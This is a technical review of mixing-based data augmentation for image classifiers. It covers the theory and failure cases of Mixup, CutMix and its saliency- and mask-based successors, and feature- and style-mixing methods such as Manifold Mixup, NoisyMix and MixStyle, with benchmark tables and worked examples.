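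A small experiment in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) fits this account. They trained a two-layer network on a version of the two moons dataset in which a nearly straight boundary can separate the classes. Ordinary training produced such a boundary, which depended almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the curved shape of the data. With Mixup, at both α = 1 and α = 1024, the boundary followed the curves. The paper also proves that the Mixup boundary can be as far from the nearest training point as half the distance between two classes. The experiment shows that Mixup can make a network use structure that ordinary training ignores, but only on two-dimensional data, where the features are known.

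### When the Mixup optimum is a different function

A network could in principle minimise the Mixup loss and still misclassify the original images. Whether this happens depends on the data and the model.

In linear regression with squared error, Mixup changes nothing. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give a short proof. If the model misses example i by r_i and example j by r_j, it misses their blend by λr_i + (1 − λ)r_j. Squaring and averaging over all pairs gives

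R_mixup = (1 − 2c) R_emp + 2c r̄²

where r̄ is the average miss and c the average of λ(1 − λ), which is 1/6 for α = 1. A least-squares fit with an intercept always has r̄ = 0, so the same fit minimises both terms. Chidambaram and colleagues found a similar case in classification. For a linear classifier on n random Gaussian points in more than 10n ln n + n − 1 dimensions (about 4,700 for 100 points), Mixup and ordinary training very probably end up with the same boundary. Mixup's benefits must therefore come from some nonlinearity in the model or the loss, or from data unlike these.

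Hanselle and colleagues then built two small datasets on which the optima differ. The first has four points at x = −1, one of them positive, and four at x = 1, three of them positive. Ordinary logistic regression matches these frequencies exactly, with predicted probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Between the two positions, the average Mixup label follows a straight line, but the logistic curve does not. At x = 0.5, the curve is at 0.634 and the line at 0.625, so Mixup slightly lowers the slope.

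The second dataset has the values 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the model is b + wx². Ordinary training fits all three points exactly with b = 0 and w = 1. But blending the two outer points equally creates a training point at x = 0 with the label 1, although the true value there is 0. With α = 1, the Mixup optimum is b = 0.35 and w = 0.70, so the model predicts 0.35 at x = 0 instead of 0.

A classifier can fail outright on data of this shape. Chidambaram and colleagues placed points at 0, 1 and 2 and put the outer two in class 1 and the middle one in class 2. They showed that the best prediction at any location is the average label of the blends that land near it. When α is very large, almost all blends are equal ones. Two of the nine ordered pairs (0 with 2, and 2 with 0) then land on the middle point with the label "class 1", and only one (the middle point with itself) lands there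 with the correct label. The optimal probability of class 1 at the middle point is therefore close to 2/3. A trained network with 512 hidden units came near that value:

| Mixing strength α | Probability of class 1 at the middle point | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | yes |
| 32 | 0.603 | no |
| 128 | 0.650 | no |

Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that if no training example lies on a line between an example of another class and any other example, the Mixup optimum classifies every training example correctly. Photographs seem to meet this condition in practice. They trained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST with α = 1024, so that nearly every blend was half and half. Accuracy on the original training images was still within 1% of that from ordinary training.

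### Manifold intrusion

In the three-point example, a blend of two class 1 points coincides with a real point of class 2. This is called manifold intrusion, where a mixed example looks like a real example of some class but carries a conflicting label. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) measured its effect in *GenLabel*, using the same arrangement shifted to −1, 0 and +1, a classifier with one adjustable parameter, squared error and α = 1. Neighbouring points are one unit apart, so the largest possible margin, or distance from the decision boundary to the nearest point, is 1/2. Blending only points of different classes achieves this margin. Adding the blends of −1 and +1 reduces it to 7/16. At this mixing strength, all three points remain on the correct side of the boundary, as in the first row of the table.

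The effect can be large on tables of measurements. On one OpenML dataset, Mixup lowered accuracy from 100% to 92.3%, and on an artificial dataset of nested circles it reduced it by 34 points. Sohn and colleagues chose these examples because Mixup fails on them. They also ran a broader test on 38 OpenML datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features, discarding every blend whose nearest real neighbour belonged to neither of its source classes. Discarding these blends raised accuracy by more than one point on 24 of the datasets and changed it by less than a point on the other 14.

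Their repair, GenLabel, keeps the blends and changes the labels. It first estimates the density p_c(x) of each class c, for example with a Gaussian distribution per class. The new label for class c is then

p_c(x) / Σ_k p_k(x)

If a blend of classes 1 and 3 falls where the densities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, its label becomes 90% class 2. Because density estimates can be wrong, the training loss may combine the new label with the original one. Sohn and colleagues report better accuracy and adversarial robustness in tests on 109 OpenML datasets.

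Densities are much harder to estimate for photographs than for 20 measurements. One version of GenLabel works on the features of a pretrained network instead, which requires training a second network. The problem also appears to be rarer with photographs. Chidambaram and colleagues used a fifth of the CIFAR data to compute the distance from mixed images to real images of a third class, and the closest pairs were 17.7 units apart on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that a deep network is flexible enough to fit both the mixed and the real images. Pixel distance is a crude test, though, because two pictures can look alike to a person and differ in almost every pixel.

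### Training for too long

Even without a collision, a mixed label is only a guess. A picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat may look plainly like a dog, or like nothing in particular. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat the difference between the mixed label and the true one as label noise and study what happens when a network trains long enough to fit it.

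Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, for up to 1,600 epochs without mirroring or cropping. They trained a new set of networks for each training length and recorded test accuracy at the point of lowest training loss. On the full CIFAR-10 set, the Mixup network's test error began to rise after about 200 epochs, although its training loss was still falling. The ordinary network's test error kept falling, and Mixup lost its advantage after about 400 epochs. With less data, the Mixup network's test error began to rise earlier. With mirroring and cropping, the rise came much later, so they extended those runs to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the test error again fell and then rose.

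Their explanation rests on a simpler regression problem in which only the last layer learns. Along each independent direction, the distance of the weight w from its correct value w* after time t is

w_t − w* = e^(−kt)(w_0 − w*) + (1 − e^(−kt)) w_noise

The first term, the initial error, fades while the second, the effect of the wrong labels, grows. If the initial error is −1 and w_noise is 0.5, the error shrinks to zero and then grows to 0.5. If both had the same sign, the error would only shrink, so the shape of the overall curve depends on the balance of directions. In a simulation, fixing λ at 0.5, where the labels are least reliable, made the rise start earlier, as it should if this explanation is right. For deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the explanation remains an argument by analogy.

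In a better test, Liu and colleagues removed the supposed cause by switching from Mixup to ordinary training partway through on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A well-timed switch prevented the rise in error, but switching too early lost some of the benefit, and switching too late did not undo the damage. This agrees with *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, which argues on quite different grounds that most of the benefit comes early in training.

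The finding matters most for small datasets with little other augmentation. On ImageNet, by contrast, mixing worked better in the longer of the runs described earlier. Mixup's advantage can also be exaggerated when the ordinary training it is compared with runs too long, as in the 2017 experiments with random labels. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise, Hanselle and colleagues found that Mixup lowered the error by 1.8 points after 60 epochs, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. When they used validation data to choose the best length for each run, the reduction was 1.9 points.

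## What changes when images are cut and pasted instead of blended?

CutMix takes each pixel from one of two photographs, so small areas of the mixed image look like ordinary photographs except at the edges of the pasted rectangle. Mixup's blended images look unnatural throughout. CutMix grew out of Cutout, a 2017 method by DeVries and Taylor that hides part of a single image.

Cutout blanks a square at a random position and leaves the label unchanged. The square usually covers a quarter of the image, which is 16 × 16 pixels on CIFAR images and 112 × 112 on 224-pixel ImageNet crops. A network that recognises dogs only by their heads has a high loss whenever the square covers the head, so it has to learn about bellies and legs too. But the network learns nothing from the blank pixels. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) fills the hole with the same region of another training image and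 gives the result a share of that image's label.

### How CutMix chooses the rectangle

For images W pixels wide and H pixels high, the procedure is:

1. Draw λ from Beta(α, α), usually with α = 1.
2. Give the box a width of W√(1 − λ) and a height of H√(1 − λ), so that its relative area is 1 − λ.
3. Draw the box's centre uniformly from the whole image.
4. Clip any part of the box that extends past the border.
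5. Copy the pixels inside the box from the second image to the same place in the first.
6. Recompute λ from the clipped box, and mix the labels with the new value.

If CutMix pastes part of a cat picture into a 224 × 224 dog picture with λ = 0.75, each side of the pasted box is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the image's side, or 112 pixels. With its centre at x = 30 and y = 100, the box runs from −26 to 86 horizontally and from 44 to 156 vertically. Clipping moves the left edge to 0, which leaves 86 × 112 = 9,632 pixels, or 19.2% of the image. The final label is therefore 80.8% dog and 19.2% cat.

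Clipping is common. A 112-pixel box stays whole only when its centre is at least 56 pixels from every border, which happens in a quarter of draws. With α = 1, the sampled λ sets an average pasted area of 50% of the image, but clipping reduces it to about 32%.

### The results of 2019

Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs with each method, then tested how well the networks located objects and how well they worked as a starting point for an object detector.

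| Training | ImageNet error (%) | Localisation accuracy (%) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.68 | 46.30 | 75.6 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 45.84 | 73.9 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 46.69 | 75.0 |
| CutMix | 21.40 | 47.25 | 76.7 |

CutMix lowered the error by 2.28 points, slightly more than replacing ResNet-50 with its 152-layer version did (21.69% error). The reported errors are the lowest validation errors reached during training, so they are slightly too low for all four methods.

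The localisation test uses class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a class score. The tester draws a box around the strongly activated region. An answer counts as correct if the class is right and the area shared by this box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover. On a dataset of 200 bird species, CutMix raised localisation accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8%. Better classification could explain part of this gain, but Mixup also improved classification and still scored below ordinary training on localisation.

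The detection column shows Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, on the Pascal VOC photographs. With another detector, SSD, CutMix raised the score by 0.9 points, and Mixup and Cutout made almost no difference.

On CIFAR-100, CutMix reduced the error of a large network, PyramidNet-200, from 16.45% to 14.47%, a record at the time. Mixup reduced it to 15.63%, and Cutout alone did not help (16.53%). CutMix also reduced the error of two much smaller networks, with 1.1 and 1.7 million weights, by two to three percentage points.

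In variants of the method tested on the same dataset, changing the label raised the error more than fixing the box size. Giving each mixed image only the label of its larger part raised the error to 15.89%, which removed most of the gain. A fixed half-and-half label gave 15.17%, and always using a 16 × 16 box gave 14.97%.

### A proof that cutting helps with rare features

The work on Mixup and rare features has a counterpart for cutting. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, compared ordinary training, Cutout and CutMix on artificial two-class data. Each image consists of at least eight patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. The network has one neuron per class and adds up their responses over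 all patches:

f(X) = Σ_p φ(w₁·x_p) − Σ_p φ(w₋₁·x_p)

Here x_p is patch p, w₁ and w₋₁ are the neurons' weights, and φ is a smoothed leaky ReLU, a function whose slope is always positive. The sign of f determines the class.

Early in training, gradient descent learns a feature faster if more images contain it, and memorises a noise patch faster if the noise is stronger. The main assumption is that these speeds are far apart and have the following order, from fastest to slowest:

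common features, strong noise, rare features, weak noise, extremely rare features

Oh and Yun also assume that each patch has many more dimensions than there are training images, which makes noise easy to memorise.

Under these assumptions, ordinary training classifies every training image correctly but learns only the common features. The network fits the other images by memorising their strong noise. The gradients from those images then become too small for it to learn their rarer features, so it can only guess on new images that contain them. Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise, which forces the network to use the rare feature in those copies. But Cutout cannot remove all the weak noise at once, so the network still doesn't learn the extremely rare features. With CutMix, the network learns the common, rare and extremely rare features.

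If 80% of images contain common features, 15% rare ones and 5% extremely rare ones, the theorems give the three methods test accuracies of about 90%, 97.5% and 100%. A simulation with these proportions and 300 training images matched the theorems on which features each method learned, although its settings did not meet all of their assumptions.

The proof for CutMix relies on its loss being convex in the contributions that individual patches make to the output, although it is not convex in the weights. At the minimum of the loss, every patch of every training image in a class contributes equally, so an extremely rare feature counts as much as a common one. Gradient descent provably gets close to this minimum. Oh and Yun infer that CutMix's advantage arises late in training, whereas in the corresponding theory for Mixup, most of the benefit comes early.

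The theory cannot show that rectangles are the best shape, because it models CutMix as swapping randomly scattered patches. It also covers only a network with two neurons and features that fit exactly into one patch. If all patches contribute equally, the noise patches do too, and Oh and Yun acknowledge that this could reduce performance on real images.

### When the pasted patch holds only background

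CutMix weights each class in the label by how much of the mixed image its photograph fills, regardless of what those pixels show. If a rectangle from a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label is 25% cat and 75% dog, even if the rectangle contains only grass or hides the dog's head. Later methods try to correct this by changing which pixels go into the mixed image or how much each class counts in the label.

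*SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) chooses the patch with a saliency map, which scores each part of an image by how much it stands out. The patch from the cat picture then probably shows some of the cat. The reported ImageNet errors were 21.26% for ResNet-50 and 20.09% for ResNet-101, against 21.40% and 20.17% for CutMix in 2019. The differences are about 70 and 40 of the 50,000 validation images, and the results come from different research groups, so they are weak evidence of an improvement.

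Picking a salient patch does not prevent it from landing on the other animal's head. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, therefore optimise the mask and also move pieces of the images:

mixed image = M ⊙ T₁(x₁) + (1 − M) ⊙ T₂(x₂)

T₁ and T₂ rearrange blocks within each image. The algorithm alternates between two steps. One keeps the arrangement fixed and chooses a mask that shows the more salient image at each location, while favouring smooth regions over scattered small pieces. The other keeps the mask fixed and solves an optimal transport problem, which moves salient blocks from hidden areas into visible ones but penalises longer moves. If both animals' heads are in the centre, the algorithm can move one aside so that both remain visible.

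*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that extend these ideas. Co-Mixup optimises a whole batch of images together and rewards both saliency and variety in the mixed images. SnapMix, designed for fine distinctions, such as between bird species, corrects the label instead of the picture, using class activation maps to estimate how much of each object is visible. If a cat patch covers 25% of the picture but contains only 5% of the cat photograph's activation, the cat's label weight falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

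In vision transformers, attention weights determine how strongly each image patch influences the result. TokenMix swaps whole patches and weights the labels with attention maps from a second, pretrained network. MixPro also masks whole patches and gradually introduces attention-based labels during training. Both methods depend on accurate attention maps. If a map highlights the grass in a cat photo, for example, the cat label would get too much weight.

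Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), in *FMix*, changed the mask for a different reason. CutMix only ever produces rectangles, which limits the number of possible mixtures and puts straight edges into every training image. FMix makes irregular masks in four steps:

1. Fill an array with random complex numbers, one for each spatial frequency.
2. Divide each number by its frequency raised to the power δ, usually 3, which suppresses fine detail.
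3. Apply an inverse Fourier transform and keep the real part, which looks like a smooth grey cloud.
4. Set the brightest share λ of the pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

For a 224-pixel image and λ = 0.75, the brightest 37,632 pixels show the first image. The area matches λ without clipping, but the visible part can still be all background. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 79.9% for FMix, 79.5% for CutMix, 77.4% for Mixup and 75.2% for ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, CutMix reached 64.1% and FMix 61.4%. Harris and colleagues also used FMix to study how masking and blending affect what networks learn, which is relevant to the later question of corruption.

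### Gains and added cost

CutMix needs almost no computation beyond copying pixels. Its refinements need more for every batch, which is worthwhile only if they improve results enough. Islam and colleagues compared most of them. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of CutMix, in percentage points. The CIFAR-100 columns are for a ResNet-18 and Swin-T, a small vision transformer, and the ImageNet column is for a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs.

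| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Swin-T | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Main added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaliencyMix | +0.95 | −0.24 | −0.03 | saliency map |
| FMix | +1.52 | +0.08 | +0.02 | Fourier transform |
| ResizeMix | +1.84 | −0.48 | +0.25 | shrinking an image |
| Puzzle Mix | +2.96 | −0.31 | +0.37 | saliency from gradients, then optimisation |
| AdAutoMix | +4.15 | +3.69 | +0.87 | learning how to mix |

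ResizeMix shrinks the entire second image and pastes it in, so the object is always present. It needs no saliency map, yet it did better than SaliencyMix on both ResNets. Puzzle Mix did better than ResizeMix on both, but its saliency map requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network before each normal training step. Islam and colleagues left Puzzle Mix and Co-Mixup out of their own method because of the computation they need per batch. AdAutoMix, which learns its mixing policy during training, had the largest gains, but Islam and colleagues describe it as compute-heavy too.

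The first column probably exaggerates the benefit of all five methods. CutMix improved on ordinary training by only 0.13 points there, compared with 4.3 points in Harris and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with a similar network.

Short training also puts CutMix at a disadvantage on ImageNet. When Harris and colleagues trained ResNet-101 for only 90 epochs, CutMix reached 76.9% accuracy at best, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training and 77.7% for FMix. In the 300-epoch runs of 2019, CutMix improved the same architecture by 1.7 points. A fair comparison with a method whose masks take more computation would therefore let CutMix use the computation it saves to train for more epochs, instead of giving both methods the same number.

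### Two designs from 2026

Islam and colleagues' InstructMixup edits one image instead of combining two. Before training, it selects salient patches, half or a quarter as wide and high as the image, and uses a generative model to change their appearance, such as texture or lighting. A pretrained classifier rejects any edit that no longer looks like the original class. During training, the method blends each patch with 20% of a fractal, rotates the salient part, blurs the rest, enlarges the patch to full size and blends it into the original picture. The label stays one-hot. For each training image, the full recipe chooses at random among this procedure, Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix.

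The reported accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is 82.9%, against 78.2% with CutMix. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it is 78.7%, against 77.2% with CutMix. Much of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from combining methods. With a larger network, ResNeXt-50, ordinary training reached 81.1%, the new procedure alone 82.4%, Puzzle Mix alone 82.9% and the full recipe 85.2%.

The figures also warrant caution. In the main comparison, InstructMixup beats an earlier version of itself by exactly 0.20 points in 18 of 20 tests and by exactly 0.30 in the other two. Gaps between averages from separate training runs would normally vary more. The timing table gives a total of 2.83 minutes for augmentation, but its components add up to 3.26 minutes and do not include the generative editing.

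TreemapMix, by Bassam and colleagues, arranges four or six complete images in one picture. It draws their shares of the area from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two parts. A treemap algorithm divides the picture into compact rectangles of those sizes, and each image is shrunk or stretched to fill one. The images then swap rectangles to make a new picture, and this repeats until every image has filled every rectangle once. Four source images therefore yield four mixed images, and no class keeps the largest rectangle.

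One version uses the areas as an ordinary mixed label with cross-entropy loss. The other uses them mainly as a ranking, with a Plackett–Luce loss:

loss = −Σ_i a_i log[p_i / (1 − Σ_j p_j)]

Here a_i is the area of class i, p_i is its predicted probability, and the inner sum runs over the classes with larger areas, so each class competes only with classes that have smaller areas or are absent. Suppose a dog fills 60% of a picture and a cat 40%. If the network predicts 0.90 for dog and 0.09 for cat, the cross-entropy loss is 1.03 and the ranking loss is 0.11. If it predicts 0.60 and 0.40, the cross-entropy loss falls to 0.67 and the ranking loss rises to 0.31. The ranking loss lets the network be confident about the largest image, which makes sense if area is only a rough guide to how much of an object is visible.

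### Do elaborate masks still beat plain CutMix?

With equal numbers of training epochs, most of the elaborate masks no longer beat CutMix on the larger vision transformers tested, though they help somewhat on small ones. The best evidence is Bassam and colleagues' 110-epoch ImageNet comparison, which also produced the Mixup results given earlier. It used the same optimizer settings for every method. The table gives accuracy in percent. TLA is another method that uses attention to correct the labels.

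| Method | ViT-Wee | ViT-Little | ViT-Medium | ViT-Betwixt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 77.94 | 79.43 | 79.80 | 80.28 |
| CutMix | 76.13 | 79.12 | 80.23 | 81.23 |
| FMix | 76.73 | 79.40 | 80.30 | 81.12 |
| SaliencyMix | 76.93 | 79.53 | 80.35 | 81.22 |
| TokenMix | 76.43 | 79.19 | 80.27 | 81.18 |
| TLA | 76.81 | 79.47 | 80.46 | 81.32 |
| ResizeMix | 76.96 | 79.51 | 80.53 | 81.44 |
| TreemapMix, cross-entropy | 77.48 | 79.60 | 80.55 | 81.22 |
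| TreemapMix, ranking | 78.01 | 80.12 | 81.05 | 81.69 |

On ViT-Wee, the smallest network, FMix, SaliencyMix and TokenMix beat CutMix by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but training without mixing beat all four. On ViT-Betwixt, the largest, none of the three beat CutMix. Their lead on ViT-Wee may be partly due to tuning. Bassam and colleagues chose the settings for these three methods from eight configurations tested on ViT-Wee, which led to mixing strengths (α) of 0.25 to 0.4. CutMix kept its usual α of 1, and strong mixing tends to harm small networks.

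ResizeMix beat CutMix on all four networks, and TreemapMix with the ranking loss beat it by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Both methods show complete images, which avoids patches of pure background without having to search for salient regions. The loss probably matters too, since TreemapMix with cross-entropy only matched CutMix on ViT-Betwixt. However, the two TreemapMix versions also differ in the number of images per picture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

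On CIFAR-100, the elaborate masks beat plain CutMix on all four networks, with SaliencyMix ahead by 0.2 to 1.2 points. But alternating between Mixup and CutMix beat SaliencyMix on three of the four.

TreemapMix's advantage also shrank with longer training. After 320 epochs on ImageNet, the ranking version's lead over the combination of Mixup and CutMix had fallen from 1.8 points to 0.9 on ViT-Wee and from 1.3 to 0.2 on ViT-Little, where the remaining lead was smaller than the variation between runs. TreemapMix also slowed image preparation. Compared with single-image augmentation, the data loader delivered 26% fewer images per second with six-image TreemapMix and 5% fewer with Mixup and CutMix. Training slows down by that much only if the graphics processor has to wait for the loader.

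## Does mixing features or domains help on data from a new source?

Mixup and CutMix combine the pixels of two images, but the same arithmetic also works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Blending whole activations lowers error on clean images more than Mixup does. But on images in an unfamiliar style, blending whole activations made a network less accurate, while blending only the statistics that carry style made it more accurate.

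### Manifold Mixup

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending to a randomly chosen depth. One training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer k at random from a fixed list, which may include the input.
2. Run a minibatch through the network up to layer k.
3. Apply Mixup there: blend the activations with a shuffled copy of themselves, and blend the labels with the same λ.
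4. Run the blend through the remaining layers, compute the loss and update all the weights, including those before layer k.

If the list contains only the input, this is ordinary Mixup. When Verma and colleagues blocked updates to the earlier layers, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.95% to 4.33%. The error was 3.82% with Mixup and 4.83% with ordinary training.

Their explanation starts from conflicting labels. Suppose an equal blend of one cat and one dog lands on the same point as a 95% dog blend of another pair, so that one point has two different labels. If the blending is done on pixels, the network can't avoid the conflict, because the images are fixed. If it is done in a hidden layer, the network can learn to move the points. If every cat sits at 0 and every dog at 1 along the direction that separates them, a blend with 30% dog always lands at 0.3, and its label always fits. Differences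 among cats along that direction would bring the conflicts back, so training pushes the network to remove them, an effect Verma and colleagues call flattening.

They proved a version of this flattening for a network flexible enough to place its features anywhere. If there are d classes and the hidden layer has D dimensions, with D at least d − 1, the loss can reach its minimum. The layers after the blend then act as a linear function, and each class can still vary in D − d + 1 directions. With ten classes, each class collapses to a single point in a nine-dimensional layer, but 503 directions remain free in a 512-dimensional one, so the theorem explains little of the flattening in a wide layer.

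The measurements are better evidence. Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and computed the singular values of each class's features, which measure how widely the features spread along successive directions. The sum of all but the largest value was 78.7 after ordinary training, 66.9 with Mixup and 41.0 with Manifold Mixup. Dropout and weight decay barely changed the sum.

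On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet had an error of 20.3% with Manifold Mixup, compared with 22.1% with Mixup and 24.0% with ordinary training. The choice of layers affects the result. On CIFAR-10, blending at the input and the first two eligible layers gave 97.2% accuracy, but blending only at the second gave 95.2%, no better than training without mixing.

Verma and colleagues also tested networks on rotated, sheared or rescaled CIFAR-100 images. On images rotated by up to 20 degrees, accuracy was 53.0% for ordinary training, 55.6% for Mixup and 60.1% for Manifold Mixup. On the most enlarged images, Manifold Mixup did slightly worse than ordinary training (11.5% against 12.7%).

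### Adding noise to the blend

Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, added one step to Manifold Mixup. After blending the activations into g̃, they disturb them with two kinds of random noise:

noisy blend = (1 + σ_mult ξ_mult) ⊙ g̃ + σ_add ξ_add

The usual settings are σ_mult = 0.2 and σ_add = 0.4. If a blended activation is 2.0 and the random draws are 0.5 and −1, it becomes (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) × 2.0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.8. The blended label doesn't change.

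Lim and colleagues extended the earlier expansion of the Mixup loss to this case. Mixup penalises steep slopes only in directions in which training images differ. Independent noise adds a penalty on slopes in every direction, which should make the network less sensitive to noise in its input. Lim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a wide 18-layer ResNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the noise columns show results at the strongest level tested.

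| Training | Clean | White noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 23.5 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary, on noisy images | 76.1 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 80.3 | 33.4 | 16.2 |
| Manifold Mixup | 79.7 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 80.9 | 55.3 | 34.4 |

Manifold Mixup alone gave almost no protection against strong noise, and training on noisy images alone gave much less than the combination. White noise is an easy test for a method that trains on similar noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, is less like the training noise, and the combination still had an advantage of more than 11 points there.

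Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *NoisyMix*, combined Noisy Feature Mixup with AugMix. For each pair of images, the network sees a noisy blend of the originals and a noisy blend of their AugMix copies. The loss has two parts:

loss = Noisy Feature Mixup loss + w × consistency term

The consistency term grows as the predictions for the two blends move further apart, and the weight w sets how much the term counts. AugMix uses a similar term.

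The table compares ResNet-50 models on ImageNet. All figures are accuracy in percent. The fourth column leaves out ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 36.2 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 39.6 |
| Manifold Mixup | 76.7 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 39.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 41.0 |
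| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

NoisyMix trains on white noise, so the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C resemble its training data. Without them, its lead over AugMix shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9. Its 4.7-point lead on ImageNet-R is more persuasive, because paintings and toys don't resemble noisy photographs. However, Erichson and colleagues compared publicly available models, so differences between training recipes could explain part of any gap in the table.

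They also removed the components one by one on CIFAR-100, using a single training recipe. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 47.4% for ordinary training, 49.5% with noise alone, 53.2% with feature mixing alone and 58.7% with both. AugMix's altered copies alone gave 64.0%, more than noise and feature mixing together. Adding the consistency term raised this to 66.9%, adding feature mixing raised it to 69.3%, and the full method reached 71.9%. Noise helped more when combined with feature mixing. It added 2.1 points to ordinary training and 5.5 points to feature mixing, but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when added to AugMix without feature mixing.

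Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) retrained these methods in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* and obtained similar results. On CIFAR-100-C, NoisyMix reached 71.6%, compared with 53.3% for both Mixup and Manifold Mixup and 49.4% for ordinary training. However, NoisyMix's calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images was much worse than that of ordinary training.

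### Domain generalization

ImageNet-R tests networks that have learned mainly from photographs. In domain generalization, by contrast, the training data come from several labelled sources, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same classes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the task as training on domains 1 to m and performing well on domain m + 1, from which the network has seen no images. Each domain d has its own distribution of images and labels, P(X^d, Y^d). Domain adaptation is easier because the network can also train on unlabelled images from the test domain.

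A pattern shared by the training domains may not hold in the new one. Every method therefore relies on an assumption about what stays the same, and nobody can check this assumption in advance.

The usual small benchmark is PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn.

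### MixStyle: blending only the style

A channel in an early layer of a convolutional network measures how strongly a simple pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears at each position in the image. The channel's mean over all positions indicates how common the pattern is, and its standard deviation indicates how much the strength varies. Neither depends on where the pattern appears, so a photograph and a sketch of the same dog can differ greatly in both, even if the dog's outline is the same.

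Research on style transfer had already shown that replacing these statistics changes an image's style and preserves its content. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, plotted the statistics from the first block of a ResNet-18 and found that the four PACS domains formed separate clusters. Their method blends the statistics of two images, x and x̃, in each channel:

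s = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

m = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

MixStyle(x) = s · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + m

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation for one image. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four positions, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. In the partner image, the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. With λ = 0.75:

1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1, −1, 1 and 1.
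2. The blended statistics are s = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 and m = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.75.
3. The new values are 2.25, 2.25, 7.25 and 7.25.

The last two positions still have the strongest response, so the spatial pattern remains. The label stays one-hot because the partner image contributes no content. MixStyle is active in half of the training steps and never at test time.

Zhou and colleagues use α = 0.1, which puts λ close to 0 or 1 in most draws. In Mixup, this would leave most images almost unmixed, but in MixStyle a λ near 0 gives the image almost all of its partner's style. Much of the training therefore uses near-complete style swaps, and complete swaps worked nearly as well as mixing (82.1% against 82.8% on PACS).

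The table gives accuracy on PACS in percent for a ResNet-18. Each column names the domain left out of training.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Mixup | 76.8 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 66.6 | 78.5 |
| CutMix | 74.6 | 71.8 | 95.6 | 65.3 | 76.8 |
| Manifold Mixup | 75.6 | 70.1 | 93.5 | 65.4 | 76.2 |
| MixStyle, random partners | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
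| MixStyle, partners from other domains | 84.1 | 78.8 | 96.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 |

Mixup, CutMix and Manifold Mixup all did worse than ordinary training, although they usually lower clean error. Manifold Mixup had the lowest average of all. MixStyle helped most on art and sketches and barely helped on photographs, where ordinary training was already 96% accurate.

Two further experiments support the idea that style causes the gain. Accuracy was only 80.4% when Zhou and colleagues took both images from the same domain. Accuracy also fell from 82.8% to 75.6% when they applied MixStyle after all four blocks of the network instead of the first three. The statistics of the last block depend mainly on the class, so blending them damages information the classifier needs.

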